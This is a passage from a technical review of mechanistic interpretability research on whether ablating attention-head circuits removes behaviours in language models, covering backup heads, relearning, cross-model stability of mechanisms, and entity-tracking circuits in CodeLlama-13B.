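### Disabling a behaviour by removing components

These errors matter when someone tries to stop a model's behaviour by deleting the components responsible. Deleting only the primary components can fail because backups take over, as they did in the IOI task. A list of components found with one kind of prompt may also miss others that produce the same behaviour on different prompts. For example, deleting only the label-copying heads found with "foo" and "bar" might leave many heads that can still copy "animal" and "food".

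Removing a small group of heads can still eliminate a behavior. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied how Gemma-2 9B learns from examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" to add one to every sum. With 16 examples in the prompt, the model followed this rule 86% of the time. Ablating six heads reduced this to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Ablating six random heads had little effect.

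But Ye and colleagues replaced the six heads' outputs with outputs from a prompt that contained ordinary addition, which may have added a signal for the ordinary sum. Permanently deleting the heads would not add that signal, so it might leave more of the behaviour intact.

Removing a much larger circuit can also stop the model from doing the task on which the circuit was found. Bayat Makou and colleagues ablated each of their 75 copying circuits while leaving the rest of the model running. Accuracy fell to 0% in 69 cases and to no more than 0.44% in the other six. The alternative circuits are therefore not independent backups, probably because they share essential steps, so removing one breaks the others. This result covers only one copying task, and removing an entire copying circuit could damage other abilities that depend on it.

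Later training could also bring back a disabled behaviour, as happened after Chhabra and colleagues disrupted the IOI circuit by fine-tuning. A test immediately after deletion wouldn't show how easily the model could relearn the behaviour.

### Can a mechanism be stable when its components change?

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that different circuits can be versions of one mechanism. On this view, the mechanism is the sequence of steps and the information that passes between them. A particular set of components is only one way to carry out those steps, so the explanation can stay the same when the components differ.

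Ye and colleagues found the same three groups of heads in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B as in Gemma-2 9B, although one group was weaker and less consistent in Mistral. They also found the mechanism in other tasks, including a letter-shifting cipher and addition in base 8. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* reports the same main steps in three model families, but with different heads and different numbers of heads.

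Sometimes the list of components also holds under new conditions. The researchers tested the 189 heads they had found in the base version of Qwen3-4B in the instruction-tuned version, without a new search. These heads alone kept 79% of the part of the margin that follows the examples, while a random set of the same size kept none. R and P were both about two and a half times as large as in the base version, so training had changed the strength of the mechanism more than it had changed which heads carry it out.

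A broad enough description will fit almost any model, which weakens this argument. Most models have heads that attend to the previous token and heads that copy information, so finding both is weak evidence that two models solve a task in the same way. Showing that a circuit from one condition works in another is stronger evidence because the test can fail, as it did for the models that had learned two rules. Even if the mechanism is stable, deleting a behaviour still requires an accurate list of components.

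### Evidence from larger models

Most of these results come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined individual heads in CodeLlama-13B. Their prompts describe the contents of seven boxes, add instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and ask what one of the boxes contains.

The researchers used path patching to trace one circuit for objects in the opening description and another for objects that an instruction adds later. Each circuit has four groups of heads with corresponding roles. The circuits shared some heads in the two groups that act at the final position, but very few in the two earlier groups. When the researchers swapped one group at a time between the circuits, the group that first connects an object to its box was the most interchangeable, even though its two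 versions shared few heads. Different heads can therefore do similar work in a model with 13 billion parameters too.

This evidence covers different sentences within one template, not natural text or self-repair. Tang and colleagues also studied Llama-3.1-70B with linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations. Probes can show that the information is present, but not which components use it. Gupta and colleagues' measurements in Pythia-12B are more direct evidence about repair after ablation, but they concern the IOI task.

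Researchers can also use a circuit to predict failures on new prompts, as the mechanism for removing objects shows. When an instruction takes an object out of a box, the model marks that object for suppression everywhere instead of only for that box. This mark could prevent the model from naming the object when it should. Tang and colleagues used the mechanism to predict several kinds of error that existing tests had missed, then found these errors in the model's answers. Cancelling the mark corrected some of the errors but not all.
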